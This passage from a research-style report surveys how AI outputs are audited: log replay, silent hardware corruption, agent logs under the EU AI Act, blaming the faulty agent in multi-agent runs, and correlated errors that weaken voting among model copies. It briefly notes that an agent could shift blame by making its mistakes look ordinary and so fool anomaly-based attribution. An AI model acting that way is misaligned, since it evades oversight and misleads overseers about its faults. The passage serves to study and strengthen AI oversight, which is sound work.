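| DiFR, token version | finds 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens | a fast rerun by the auditor | needs the seed, and thousands of tokens for subtle changes |
| Verde | correct result if one provider is honest | about four times the computation | useless if all providers agree on a wrong result |

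### Hardware that miscalculates during training

Replay works best when one organisation holds everything the log must contain and nobody is trying to cheat, as when a company trains its own model on thousands of chips. Occasionally a chip gives a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. The wrong number then enters the model's weights, and the damage may appear much later or never be traced.

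In its *Gemini* (2023) report, Google expected hardware corruption to affect training every week or two. Its engineers made the training deterministic so they could rerun a computation and see whether the result changed. This could still take many hours on large runs, according to the *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report. For that model, the system immediately repeated any training step with suspicious measurements and compared checksums from each chip to find the one at fault. It repeated about 0.25% of all steps, and 6% of the repeats revealed hardware corruption. The other 94% were false alarms, but they did little harm, since a repeated step takes no longer than the original and doesn't by itself mark any chip as faulty.

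Other companies have the problem too. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) cites a finding that silent data corruption caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions in the training of Meta's Llama 3. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that numerical problems and silent corruption together caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total, in a run on 32,000 GPUs. The second figure covers a broader category, so the two don't show that the problem is growing. To find bad machines, the engineers had individual machines run the same short piece of training deterministically, since healthy machines should all end up with the same weights.

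Repeating every step would double the computation needed for training, so the main question is which steps to repeat. Altenbernd (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, looks for unusual changes to the weights and recomputes the latest step when one appears. This worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. But Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that the most lasting damage came from errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier words a model attends to. These errors barely show in measurements like Altenbernd's, so *TrainSDC* always computes the queries and keys twice and only monitors the rest for anomalies. This added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time.

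Running a computation twice on the same chip catches only intermittent errors. If the chip makes the same mistake each time, the two results will match, so catching the error requires comparing them with a result from another chip.

### Logs for AI agents, and what the law requires

An AI agent is a model that works through a task by repeatedly calling tools, for example to search a database and then send an email. PeerReview's hash chain can record each prompt, model output, tool call and reply as an entry, without any change to the chain's design. As in PeerReview, someone other than the agent's operator has to hold the authenticators, and each tool has to sign its replies.

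Song's 2026 design has a similar mechanism for multi-turn conversations. It ties each response to the customer's request and to the state left by the previous response, so the provider can't reuse an old answer or secretly drop a turn. The design is still a research prototype, and it explicitly does not cover whether the tools' replies were true.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and other articles will require companies to keep these logs for at least six months. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. The National Law Review gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. For AI built into products like medical devices, Data Protection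 Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives 2 August 2028.

Article 12 is about tracing risks and monitoring how a system performs. It doesn't mention hash chains or signatures, and it doesn't require enough detail to replay a model's output. A log that its operator can edit may therefore satisfy the law, unless the technical standards still in preparation require more.

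### What a passed replay proves

If an exact replay succeeds, the declared model produces the recorded output from the recorded inputs. This rules out a substituted model, a doctored answer and a transient hardware error, but it does not prove that the output is correct.

Suppose a pharmacy's language model tells a customer that eight tablets a day are safe when the limit is four. Replaying the record will produce the same answer every time, so the audit will not detect the error. PeerReview likewise cannot detect bugs in its reference implementation, but the designers can at least compare that program with what they meant it to do. A language model's weights are the only complete description of its behaviour, so a model that runs exactly as trained has followed its protocol, however bad its advice.

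The bug at Anthropic is a borderline case. The fault was in the software that picked the tokens, not in the weights. An auditor who replayed the log with a correct copy of that software could have caught the fault, but one who used the provider's own version would have reproduced the Thai characters and passed the log.

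## How well can the AI component at fault be picked out of a record?

Suppose that five AI agents work together to answer a question: what will a museum visit cost for two adults and a child?

1. The planner divides up the work.
2. The searcher opens the museum's website and reports last year's prices.
3. The checker, whose job is to verify prices, approves them.
4. The calculator adds them up correctly.
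5. The writer sends the user the total, which is wrong.

Every agent signed its messages, and a replay confirms that each model produced the text in the log, but this isn't enough to determine whose contribution was the fault. The searcher used the wrong page, the checker should have noticed, and the planner could have asked for current prices.

Researchers call this problem failure attribution, and the goal is usually to tell developers what to fix. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and sorts its methods into data-driven, constraint-guided and causal-inference approaches.

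### The decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition of a decisive error. An agent's mistake in a failed run is decisive if the run would have succeeded with a correct action in its place, keeping all earlier steps the same and letting later steps change to fit. In symbols, Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, where τ is the original run, τ′ is the corrected run, and Z is 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the fault.

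In the museum example, correcting either the searcher's step or the checker's would have produced the right total. The searcher acted first, so it gets the blame.

The log contains only τ, the run that actually happened. To obtain τ′, the corrected run, someone has to decide what the searcher should have written and then work out how the other agents would have responded. PeerReview avoids this problem because its reference implementation determines the correct output for every input, whereas replaying a language model only reproduces its mistake.

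The definition is also loose about the later steps, which Zhang and colleagues adjust "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the first mistake in a run decisive, even if a later agent could easily have recovered from it. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead rerun the system from the corrected step. This can be tested, but the result depends partly on chance, because agents rarely do exactly the same thing twice. If the museum team gets the right total in four out of ten reruns without any correction, one success after a correction is weak evidence that the correction helped. An investigator would have to compare success rates over many reruns with and without the correction.

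*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead places the fault at the earliest point where failure becomes inevitable. The run can still recover while an agent whose job is to catch the error has yet to act, so in the museum example the checker would be at fault. Both definitions are reasonable, but they put different components at fault in the same record.

### The first benchmark

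Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When to measure how well a model can find the decisive error. It contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The systems were trying to answer questions that required steps such as browsing the web or reading files. Of the logs, 126 are short and come from systems assembled by an algorithm. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, and are several times longer. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. They were unsure about 15–30% of their own labels and settled those by discussion.

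The researchers then had a language model, mainly GPT-4o, look for the same agent and step in three ways:

- All-at-once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step-by-step: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on that half until one step is left.

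All-at-once was best at finding the agent at fault, with 53.5% accuracy, and step-by-step was best at finding the decisive step, with 14.2%. Random guessing under the same conditions would average about 21% for agents and 12% for steps, so the best method for steps barely beat chance. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

### Three later methods

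Later researchers have mostly tried to reduce what the model has to read. One approach is to work out which steps depend on which. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, do this with fixed rules:

1. Keep every step by the agent that gave the final answer.
2. Link steps to earlier ones through handoffs, such as one agent assigning work to another, and through distinctive content that recurs, such as an unusual number.
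3. Follow these links back through the work of the agent that last handed over to the final one, and include any steps by other agents that link directly to the steps selected so far.
4. Give a language model these steps in detail, with a brief overview of the whole run, and ask it once for the decisive error.

In the museum example, last year's ticket price would link the writer's total back to the searcher. Other methods use a model to build the dependency graph, which takes more computation. When Luo and colleagues reran one of these, CHIEF, it used about ten times as many tokens as CoLFA and found fewer of the decisive steps.

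DuoTrace, from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, looks for unusual steps before anyone assigns blame. Its developers train a neural network to compress and reconstruct the steps of successful runs. The network reconstructs unfamiliar steps badly, so a large error marks a step as suspicious. An early mistake can make everything after it look odd too, so DuoTrace gives extra weight to a sudden rise:

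R = Z + α × max(0, Z − Zₚ)

Here Z is the step's reconstruction error relative to the rest of the run, Zₚ is the same figure for the step that called it, and α sets the weight given to the rise from Zₚ to Z. Suppose the planner calls the searcher, which calls the checker, and the checker repeats the old prices. If Z is 0.1 for the planner, 1.2 for the searcher and 1.3 for the checker, and α is 1, the searcher scores 1.2 + 1.1 = 2.3 and the checker 1.3 + 0.1 = 1.4, so the searcher ranks first. DuoTrace keeps the top 20% of steps, plus the steps that called them and those they called, and passes these to a language model for a verdict.

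Narrowing a log down to a set of suspect steps works better than picking out the one at fault. On the long Who&When logs, the filter ranked the labelled step in the top 20% in 91% of cases, but the best combination of filter and judge picked it out in only 31%. The DuoTrace paper also says that its scores don't establish causal responsibility, since a step can be unusual without being harmful, and a serious mistake can look normal.

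*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies the agent, step and type of error behind a failure without a language model. It first turns each record in the log into counts of words and short strings of characters, weighted so that rarer ones count for more. During training, it compares the faulty record in each labelled failure with the other records from the same run and learns weights that make the faulty one score higher. On a new failure, it picks the record with the highest score and takes the agent and step from its header. A second classifier then uses only that record to classify the error. The agent, step and type of error were all correct in 77% of cases, compared with 69% when the classifier used the whole log, which mixes the original error with its consequences.

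### How much have the scores improved?

Stronger models have helped as well as better methods. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted several recent models directly. Their percentages fit a test set of 63 short and 28 long logs, about half of Who&When. The table compares one of these models with other results on the dataset, giving the percentage of correct answers:

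| Method | Reported by | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Zhang and colleagues | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, best result in each column | Zhang and colleagues | 54.3 | 25.5 | 55.2 | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, direct prompt | Zheng and colleagues | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |
| ReCast | Jin and colleagues | – | 45.4 | – | 33.3 |
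| CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Luo and colleagues | 71.4 | 52.4 | 65.5 | 32.8 |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | Zhang, Wang and colleagues | 72.2 | 58.7 | 72.4 | 31.0 |

CORRECT, in the last row, gives patterns from past errors to the judging model. With DuoTrace as a filter, it found the right agent in 72.3% of all 184 logs and the right step in 50.0%, the highest scores in the table for the full dataset. These scores are much higher than the 2025 results, but the test conditions differ and newer models may have seen the public labels during training.

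A model's internal activity may also contain information that its answer leaves out. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of small models as they read the logs. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of short logs, while the model itself found it in 14.3% with the best of three prompts. Training may account for part of the gap, since only the classifier learned from labelled failures.

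Accuracy is lower on harder data. On LongRCA, a set of 1,140 runs that average 156 steps, CoLFA found the exact step in at most 23.6% of cases and came within five steps in 36.2%. Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 natural failures with much fuller records. Their best method could restart the system from a suspicious step and test the effect of a change, but this raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

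### Planted errors are easier to find

Some scores are much higher. Jin and colleagues report 91.4% step accuracy on Who&When Pro, and RecordRoute reaches 90.9%. Who&When Pro was built by planting an error in a successful run and keeping the run if it then failed. This supplies the missing counterfactual, because the run succeeded without the error.

But a planted error may be recognisable for reasons unrelated to its being a mistake. When Duan and colleagues masked the content words in the records, RecordRoute still found the right step in 86.8% of cases. On agent frameworks it hadn't seen in training, it found the right step in 49.0%, slightly fewer than a rule that always blames the last step. When they trained and tested it on natural failures, it scored 27.1% on TraceElephant and 37.5% on the short logs from Who&When. These results suggest that the 91% reflects traces left by the planting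 more than an ability to judge mistakes.

*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage for trained models on TracerTraj, whose labels come partly from planted errors. Its model found 63.3% of the steps, compared with 32.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a direct prompt. When Duan and colleagues retrained ASCon on TraceElephant, it found 18.8%.

To prevent this, *CatchBench* (2026) requires that each planted error match a documented way in which agents fail, and that a simple program looking only for signs of tampering be unable to find it.

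### When experts disagree about the culprit

Incomplete logs are part of the difficulty. Who&When includes what agents wrote but omits much of what they received, such as their instructions. Chen and colleagues judge that in at least 21% of its cases, a developer couldn't reliably identify the component at fault from the outputs alone. On their own benchmark, hiding the agents' inputs and the description of the system cut one method's step accuracy from 30% to 17%.

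Full records don't remove the disagreement, though. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts read 289 logs and independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. The experts often had different ideas of how the task should have gone. If one thinks an agent should have searched the web first and another thinks it was fine to start by writing code, they will blame different steps.

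In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. They instead asked each model several times, ranked the steps by how often it blamed them, and compared that ranking with the experts'. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on long logs and 0.79 on short ones, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. The models are useful for listing steps that may be at fault. But if qualified people can defend several answers, the case for punishing any one agent is weaker, however well a model predicts their opinions.

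### Accusations without proof

PeerReview never exposes a correct node as long as its assumptions hold, but failure attribution has no such guarantee. The usual task is to name one agent per failure, so a miss normally means accusing the wrong one. The best method in the table is 72.3% accurate, which means it picks the wrong agent in 51 of the 184 failures, according to the experts' labels.

A third party also cannot check the verdict the way a node checks a PeerReview proof. Anyone can run the judge again, but In and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same model often identified different steps as the fault, and that different models disagreed even more. Combining models from different companies improved the ranking of suspects, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that combining several automated judges does not by itself make attribution reliable. Several judges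 can miss the same thing, and a majority vote would then confirm the error.

The judge may have the same blind spot as the agent it is judging. In Who&When, GPT-4o ran all the agents in the automatically assembled teams and was also the main judge. If a model's training data contains last year's museum prices, a judge running on that model may see no error in the searcher's report. An independent source of truth can help. When GPT-4o read the short logs step by step, it found the faulty step in 25.5% of them if given the correct final answer, compared with 15.3% without it.

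These tests also use natural or planted mistakes, and none includes an agent that tries to shift blame. A method that looks for unusual steps or telltale wording would be easier to fool than PeerReview, because an agent could learn to make its mistakes look ordinary.

### What attribution is good for

A developer can use an attribution that is often wrong, because a false lead wastes only some time. Even a rough location helps. In the museum example, a developer who looks at steps 2 and 3 can tell the searcher to check the year and the checker to reject undated prices, without deciding which was at fault.

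Methods for finding the agent at fault are more reliable when their results are totaled over many failures than when they judge a single one. In the long Who&When logs, all three of the original methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that caused the most failures, although they were often wrong about individual logs.

The book-length guide *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends ruling out the test and the environment before blaming the agent. One way is to change either the agent or its surroundings, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the failure changes too. The guide has a human sign the attribution and keeps it separate from the automated proposal.

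The best check on an attribution is whether the repair works. *AgentCheck* (2026) lets developers replay the same fault on their own agent, apply a fix and see whether the failure goes away. It treats a model's diagnosis as a secondary signal because models are unreliable judges. Luo and colleagues have not yet tested whether correcting the steps CoLFA picks out makes the runs succeed.

Penalties need stronger evidence. If a contract fined the supplier of the agent identified by the best method, more than a quarter of the fines would go to the wrong supplier. The signed log can still be used to prove narrower claims, for example that the checker approved a particular page. If the protocol also requires the checker to reject any page without the current year on it, a simple program can test the approval against that rule. A violation is a commission fault, which anyone can verify without deciding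 whether it caused the wrong total.

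## How often do AI copies fail together?

Voting and cross-checking reduce errors only as far as the models involved fail on different inputs.

Reliability amplification, which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2016, depends on how often copies of an AI fail together. It aims to make an AI agent that occasionally behaves badly do so much less often. Three copies of the agent discuss what to do, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system carries out the most popular one. If each copy behaves badly with a small probability ε, independently of the others, the probability that two or more do so is only about 3ε², or 0.03% when ε is 1%.

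The scheme assumes that a good copy behaves well on every input. If an input makes each copy fail 60% of the time, a majority vote of three copies fails about 65% of the time, so voting makes things slightly worse. Christiano treated such inputs as a separate problem.

Good copies must also be able to recognise each other's good answers. If a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each of three copies picks an answer at random, their proposals will usually all differ. If the copies can't tell good answers from bad, the risk of choosing the bad one is still 1% after voting.

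### Independently written programs

Software engineers had tested a similar assumption decades earlier. In N-version programming, several people write separate programs from one specification, and the system runs them all and takes the majority output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of another, heavily tested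 program.

Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. More than one, when checking whether three points lie on a line, allowed for an angle of 0° but forgot 180°. Knight and Leveson suggest that programmers may make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or because testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

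Knight and Leveson tested only one small application, and they concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Some proponents of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of describing it inaccurately.

The main obstacle to the method was the cost of writing several programs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with it again because language models write programs cheaply. If one model writes all the versions, though, the gain in reliability depends on how often it makes the same mistake in more than one version.

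### How to measure shared errors

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so overall agreement says little about shared errors. Researchers use more specific measures:

- Agreement when both are wrong is the share of the questions two models both miss on which they give the same wrong answer. With four options, picking a wrong one at random gives one third.
- The all-wrong rate is the share of questions that every model misses. A vote that picks one of the models' answers can't be right on these questions.
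- The effective number of copies is the number of independent copies, equally accurate, that would all fail together as rarely as the real ones. If one copy is wrong with probability e and all of them are wrong together with probability F, it equals ln F / ln e. Three copies that always fail together count as one.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that the all-wrong rate can't be calculated from pairs of models. Take three models that are each wrong on half of all questions, with their errors arranged in one of two ways:

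| Arrangement | None wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Second | 0% | 75% | 0% | 25% |

In both arrangements, any two models are both wrong on 25% of questions, the same rate as if they were independent. Someone who checked only pairs would miss the difference in the last column.

### Repeated samples from one model

In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) measured shared errors with Hanabi, a card game in which players cooperate by giving each other hints. In their version, each player secretly follows one of two conventions about what a hint means. Language models read the opening rounds of 250 games and inferred every player's convention. Each player had three observers, so a team could still avoid some of the damage if one observer was right.

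The table covers players who had received a hint, since the models had no evidence about the others:

| Team of three observers | One observer wrong | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, measured | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini copies | 32.4% | 3.4% | 15.8% | 1.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 copies | 26.0% | 1.8% | 12.6% | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 copies | 12.5% | 0.2% | 9.0% | 1.16 |
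| Claude Opus 5.5 copies | 11.5% | 0.15% | 9.0% | 1.11 |
| different Claude models | 17.4% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 1.48 |
| Claude models and GPT-5.4-mini | 20.4% | 0.9% | 7.5% | 1.63 |

Opus 5.5 made about a third as many errors as GPT-5.4-mini, but its three copies failed together more than half as often as GPT-5.4-mini's did. When one Opus sample misread a player, the other three all misread that player too 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini. Opus will therefore repeat most of its mistakes if asked again.

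Giving the model longer to think didn't help. At the highest reasoning setting, Opus used 13 times as many tokens per answer, was no more accurate about players with hints, and had an effective number of 1.10. The result may depend on the task, since Beaumaster and Schrater used one game and one family of prompts. But Chen also found strong repetition on a general knowledge test, where the errors of repeated samples from one model had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 for different models of similar accuracy.

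### Different models from one developer

Mixing models from one developer makes shared failures somewhat less common. In the Hanabi test, all three observers failed together in 7.5% of cases when they were different Claude models and 9.0% when they were copies of Opus, even though the mixed team was less accurate on average.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied this on a larger scale, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. The HuggingFace data covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the Helm data covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. After adjusting for accuracy, they found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they had the same developer, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 points on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points on HuggingFace.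 The Helm data didn't include architecture.

These effects are modest, though some pairs of models make much more similar errors. Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed, which Kim and colleagues attribute to one model being based on the other.

### Models from different developers

Models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. Averaged across all pairs of models, when both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% of the time on HuggingFace. Random choice would give 33% on Helm and 12.7% on HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options. For one Google model and one from the company Writer, about 22% of the test consisted of questions they both missed, and they gave the same answer on 99.9% of those, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

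Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even after accounting for developer and architecture. Similar errors make both voting and cross-checking less reliable. When they used one model's answers to grade the others, the grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

Chen measured how often 67 AI models from 21 developers all fail on the same problem. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1% because there were so few of these problems. A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation between pairs of AI models predicted only 2.1%. This prediction fell further short as Chen added AI models, which suggests that nearly all of them fail on the same small set of problems.

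On a test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models from 12 developers 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The 87% describes all the failing models on a question, so it isn't directly comparable with the 60% for pairs on Helm. Models answered more like others of similar ability than like others from the same developer. Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

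A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the legal questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one. Manrique and colleagues blame correlated errors for the vote's poor result. Unequal ability must have contributed too, because the weakest model scored only 57.7% and its vote counted as much as the best model's.

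### Can shared errors be predicted?

Someone choosing models for a team would like to know in advance which of them make different mistakes. Developers seldom publish enough about training to judge this, so Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, look for differences in how models produce text, using only the text itself. They collected repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them with a file compressor:

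distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Here C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and C(xy) is the compressed size of the two texts joined. If y repeats many of the patterns in x, the joined text compresses to little more than the size of one text alone, and the distance is small. Texts can also compress well together because they use the same characters equally often. To adjust for this, Tieman and Markou repeated the measurement on scrambled versions of the texts.

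They then compared the distances with the models' mistakes on ten separate benchmarks. For each pair, they took the cases in which at least one model was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. They corrected this for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected figure accounts for how often each model is wrong and how many other models give each wrong answer. κ is 0 if a pair shares no more mistakes than expected by chance. It averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar text patterns and 0.086 for the least similar, but stayed at about 0.14 regardless of how similar two models' answers were in meaning.

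The rank correlation between distance and shared errors was −0.216 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity in meaning. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clearly negative on only four. The method could help shortlist models, but the correlation is too weak to establish that two particular models will fail separately.

### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Some overlap is unavoidable because some questions are harder than others. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that how much agreement counts as excess depends on the baseline one chooses. They use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Once they allow for difficulty, much of the apparent correlation between models disappears.

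Beaumaster and Schrater reached a similar conclusion. Across all players, with or without hints, three copies of Opus 5.5 were wrong together 18.6 times as often as independent copies. Difficulty and accuracy alone predict about 11 times, and the model's own tendencies account for the remaining factor of about 1.7. That extra factor disappeared in the mixed teams, but the effect of difficulty remained. Difficulty also leads people to make mistakes together. In a large image-labelling dataset, three people were all wrong about an image 39 times as often as independence predicts.

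The reason copies fail together doesn't affect whether a vote fails. Knight and Leveson noted that, for users of their programs, it matters only that the programs fail on the same input. But the remedy depends on the reason. Adding a different model can help with mistakes peculiar to one model, while a question that is hard for every model needs better evidence, such as the text of the relevant law, or a system that declines to answer.

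Flawed questions also inflate the figures. If the answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly count as wrong and appear to share a mistake. Of the five legal questions that all 15 models missed, one referred to a document the models didn't have, one was ambiguous and one depended on a disputed legal doctrine. That leaves two fairly clear failures out of 305. Another of the ten hardest questions had a contradictory answer option, "thirty percent (10%)".

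The mathematics result is also sensitive to such errors because it depends on only 17 problems. If five of them had faulty answer keys, the all-wrong rate would fall from 5.2% to 3.6%. Chen's programming test is better protected because it includes only problems for which the grader accepts a known correct solution. All 18 models in that test still failed the same five of the 63 problems.

Question format also affects how often models fail together. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that all 52 models missed. But lucky guesses make a unanimous failure very unlikely with that many models. If every model guessed at random among four options, all 52 would miss a given question only about three times in ten million. Chen then gave 18 models the questions without the options, and a panel of five language models graded the answers. All 18 models were wrong on 10 of the 79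 questions with complete results.

### When combining models still helps

The vote that lost to Gemini 3.1 Pro on Colombian law still beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average accuracy was only 74.6%. A vote may therefore be sensible for someone who doesn't know which model is best. For someone with a reliable ranking, using the best model alone would have been cheaper and more accurate.

Chen also found that the mix of abilities in a team affects how well voting works. Across all 455 teams of three from a group of 15 models, a majority vote scored on average 10 percentage points below the team's best member on a hard test and 2 points below it on an easier set. The weaker members often outvoted the strongest one. Chen also compared three answers from different models of similar accuracy with three repeated samples from the best of those models. The mixed team won by an average of 2.7 points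 and came out ahead in all 60 ways of dividing up the samples. On mathematics, where different models' errors were more alike, its advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

Components that back each other up need to fail separately, but shared errors can be an advantage when a task needs every component to be right, as in a chain of steps. Beaumaster and Schrater give the example of two beliefs that are each right 80% of the time. Both are right 64% of the time if their errors are independent, but 80% of the time if their errors always coincide.

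## What does an audit show when every copy fails together?

If every copy of a component gives the same wrong answer, a vote will accept it. An audit may detect the error, depending on what the auditor compares the copies with.

Consider again PeerReview's toy server, which has ten units to allocate and must put a request on hold if too few are left. Suppose five machines run the server's program on the same requests, and clients accept the majority's answer. Client A holds 5 units when client C requests 8, so the machines should put C on hold.

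| What is wrong | Majority's response to C | What replaying the logs shows |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder has altered one machine | correct | that machine is faulty |
| An intruder has altered all five machines, but not the auditor's reference | wrong | all five are faulty |
| The program has a bug, and so does the reference | wrong | nothing |
| The program has a bug, and someone later corrects the reference | wrong | which old responses were wrong |

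### When the auditor has a sound reference

With one altered machine, both approaches work. The other four outvote it, and a replay exposes it.

When all five machines are altered, they vote unanimously for the wrong result. The auditor's copy of the program puts C's request on hold, but each of the five logs shows a grant, so the auditor gets a separate proof against each machine. In their 2006 paper, Haeberlen and colleagues point out that masking works only while fewer than a third of the nodes are faulty, whereas a correct node can detect faults whatever the fraction. The ePOST test was above the one-third limit, since all three nodes that held the object were faulty.

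If the owners of all the machines refuse to hand over their logs, someone has to compel them, as the court does in IA-CCF. Shamis and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect a court to audit a long history, so their court has to rerun at most the transactions between two consecutive checkpoints.

An audit's result depends on where the reference copy of the program comes from. According to the 2006 paper, a node's verdicts are reliable only if it has a valid copy, such as one signed by a trusted authority. PeerReview lets a node use its own copy as a shortcut, which is risky when one attack can alter many machines. An altered witness would find that the logs of other altered machines match its own program, and would accuse the machines that still run the original. A signed copy doesn't help if the attacker changed the program before the authority signed it.

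### When the reference has the same bug

Now suppose nobody has broken in, but the programmer forgot to subtract granted units from the stock. All five machines grant C's request, and so does the reference. Each machine kept a single log and signed no conflicting statements, so the audit exposes none of them.

This result is correct under the definition of a Byzantine fault. The machines ran the program they were supposed to run, so a detector that exposed them would be reporting correct nodes as faulty.

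To find the bug, the auditor needs to check the logs against something other than the program. The designers' rule that a server never lends more than ten units would be enough. A short script could add up the grants and releases in each log and report that 13 units were out at once. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest using a specification in this way for BGP, the protocol that routes traffic between internet providers, because it has formal rules. They also mention electronic voting, where a court could inspect the tamper-evident record if someone contests the result.

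The script would show that the program is wrong, not that any of the machines departed from it.

### How much does voting help when some errors are shared?

In practice, copies share some of their errors and not others. Suppose that five copies of a model each err on 5% of inputs. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three of them err is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

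Suppose that 2 of those 5 percentage points are errors that all the copies make together. On the other 98% of inputs, each copy errs independently with probability 3/98, or about 3.06%, which keeps its overall error rate at 5%. The majority is then wrong on the shared 2% of inputs and on about another 0.03%, for a total of 2.03%. That is about 17 times the rate for independent copies, although each copy is as accurate as before.

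Adding copies barely helps:

| Copies | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, 2 points shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 2.27% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 2.03% |
| 11 | 0.0006% | 2.00% |

If the copies give the same wrong answer whenever they fail together, a cross-check can't detect 40% of each copy's errors, because all five copies agree. It misses almost 99% of the majority's errors for the same reason. An operator who investigates every disagreement would look at about 14% of inputs, and the majority is right in all but about 0.2% of those. The operator would never look at the 2% of inputs where all five copies are wrong.

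Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, prove a general theorem about this limit. They assume that each input has its own failure rate, and that the copies fail independently at that rate. As the number of copies grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of inputs on which a copy is more likely to fail than not. (Inputs with a failure rate of exactly one half count half.)

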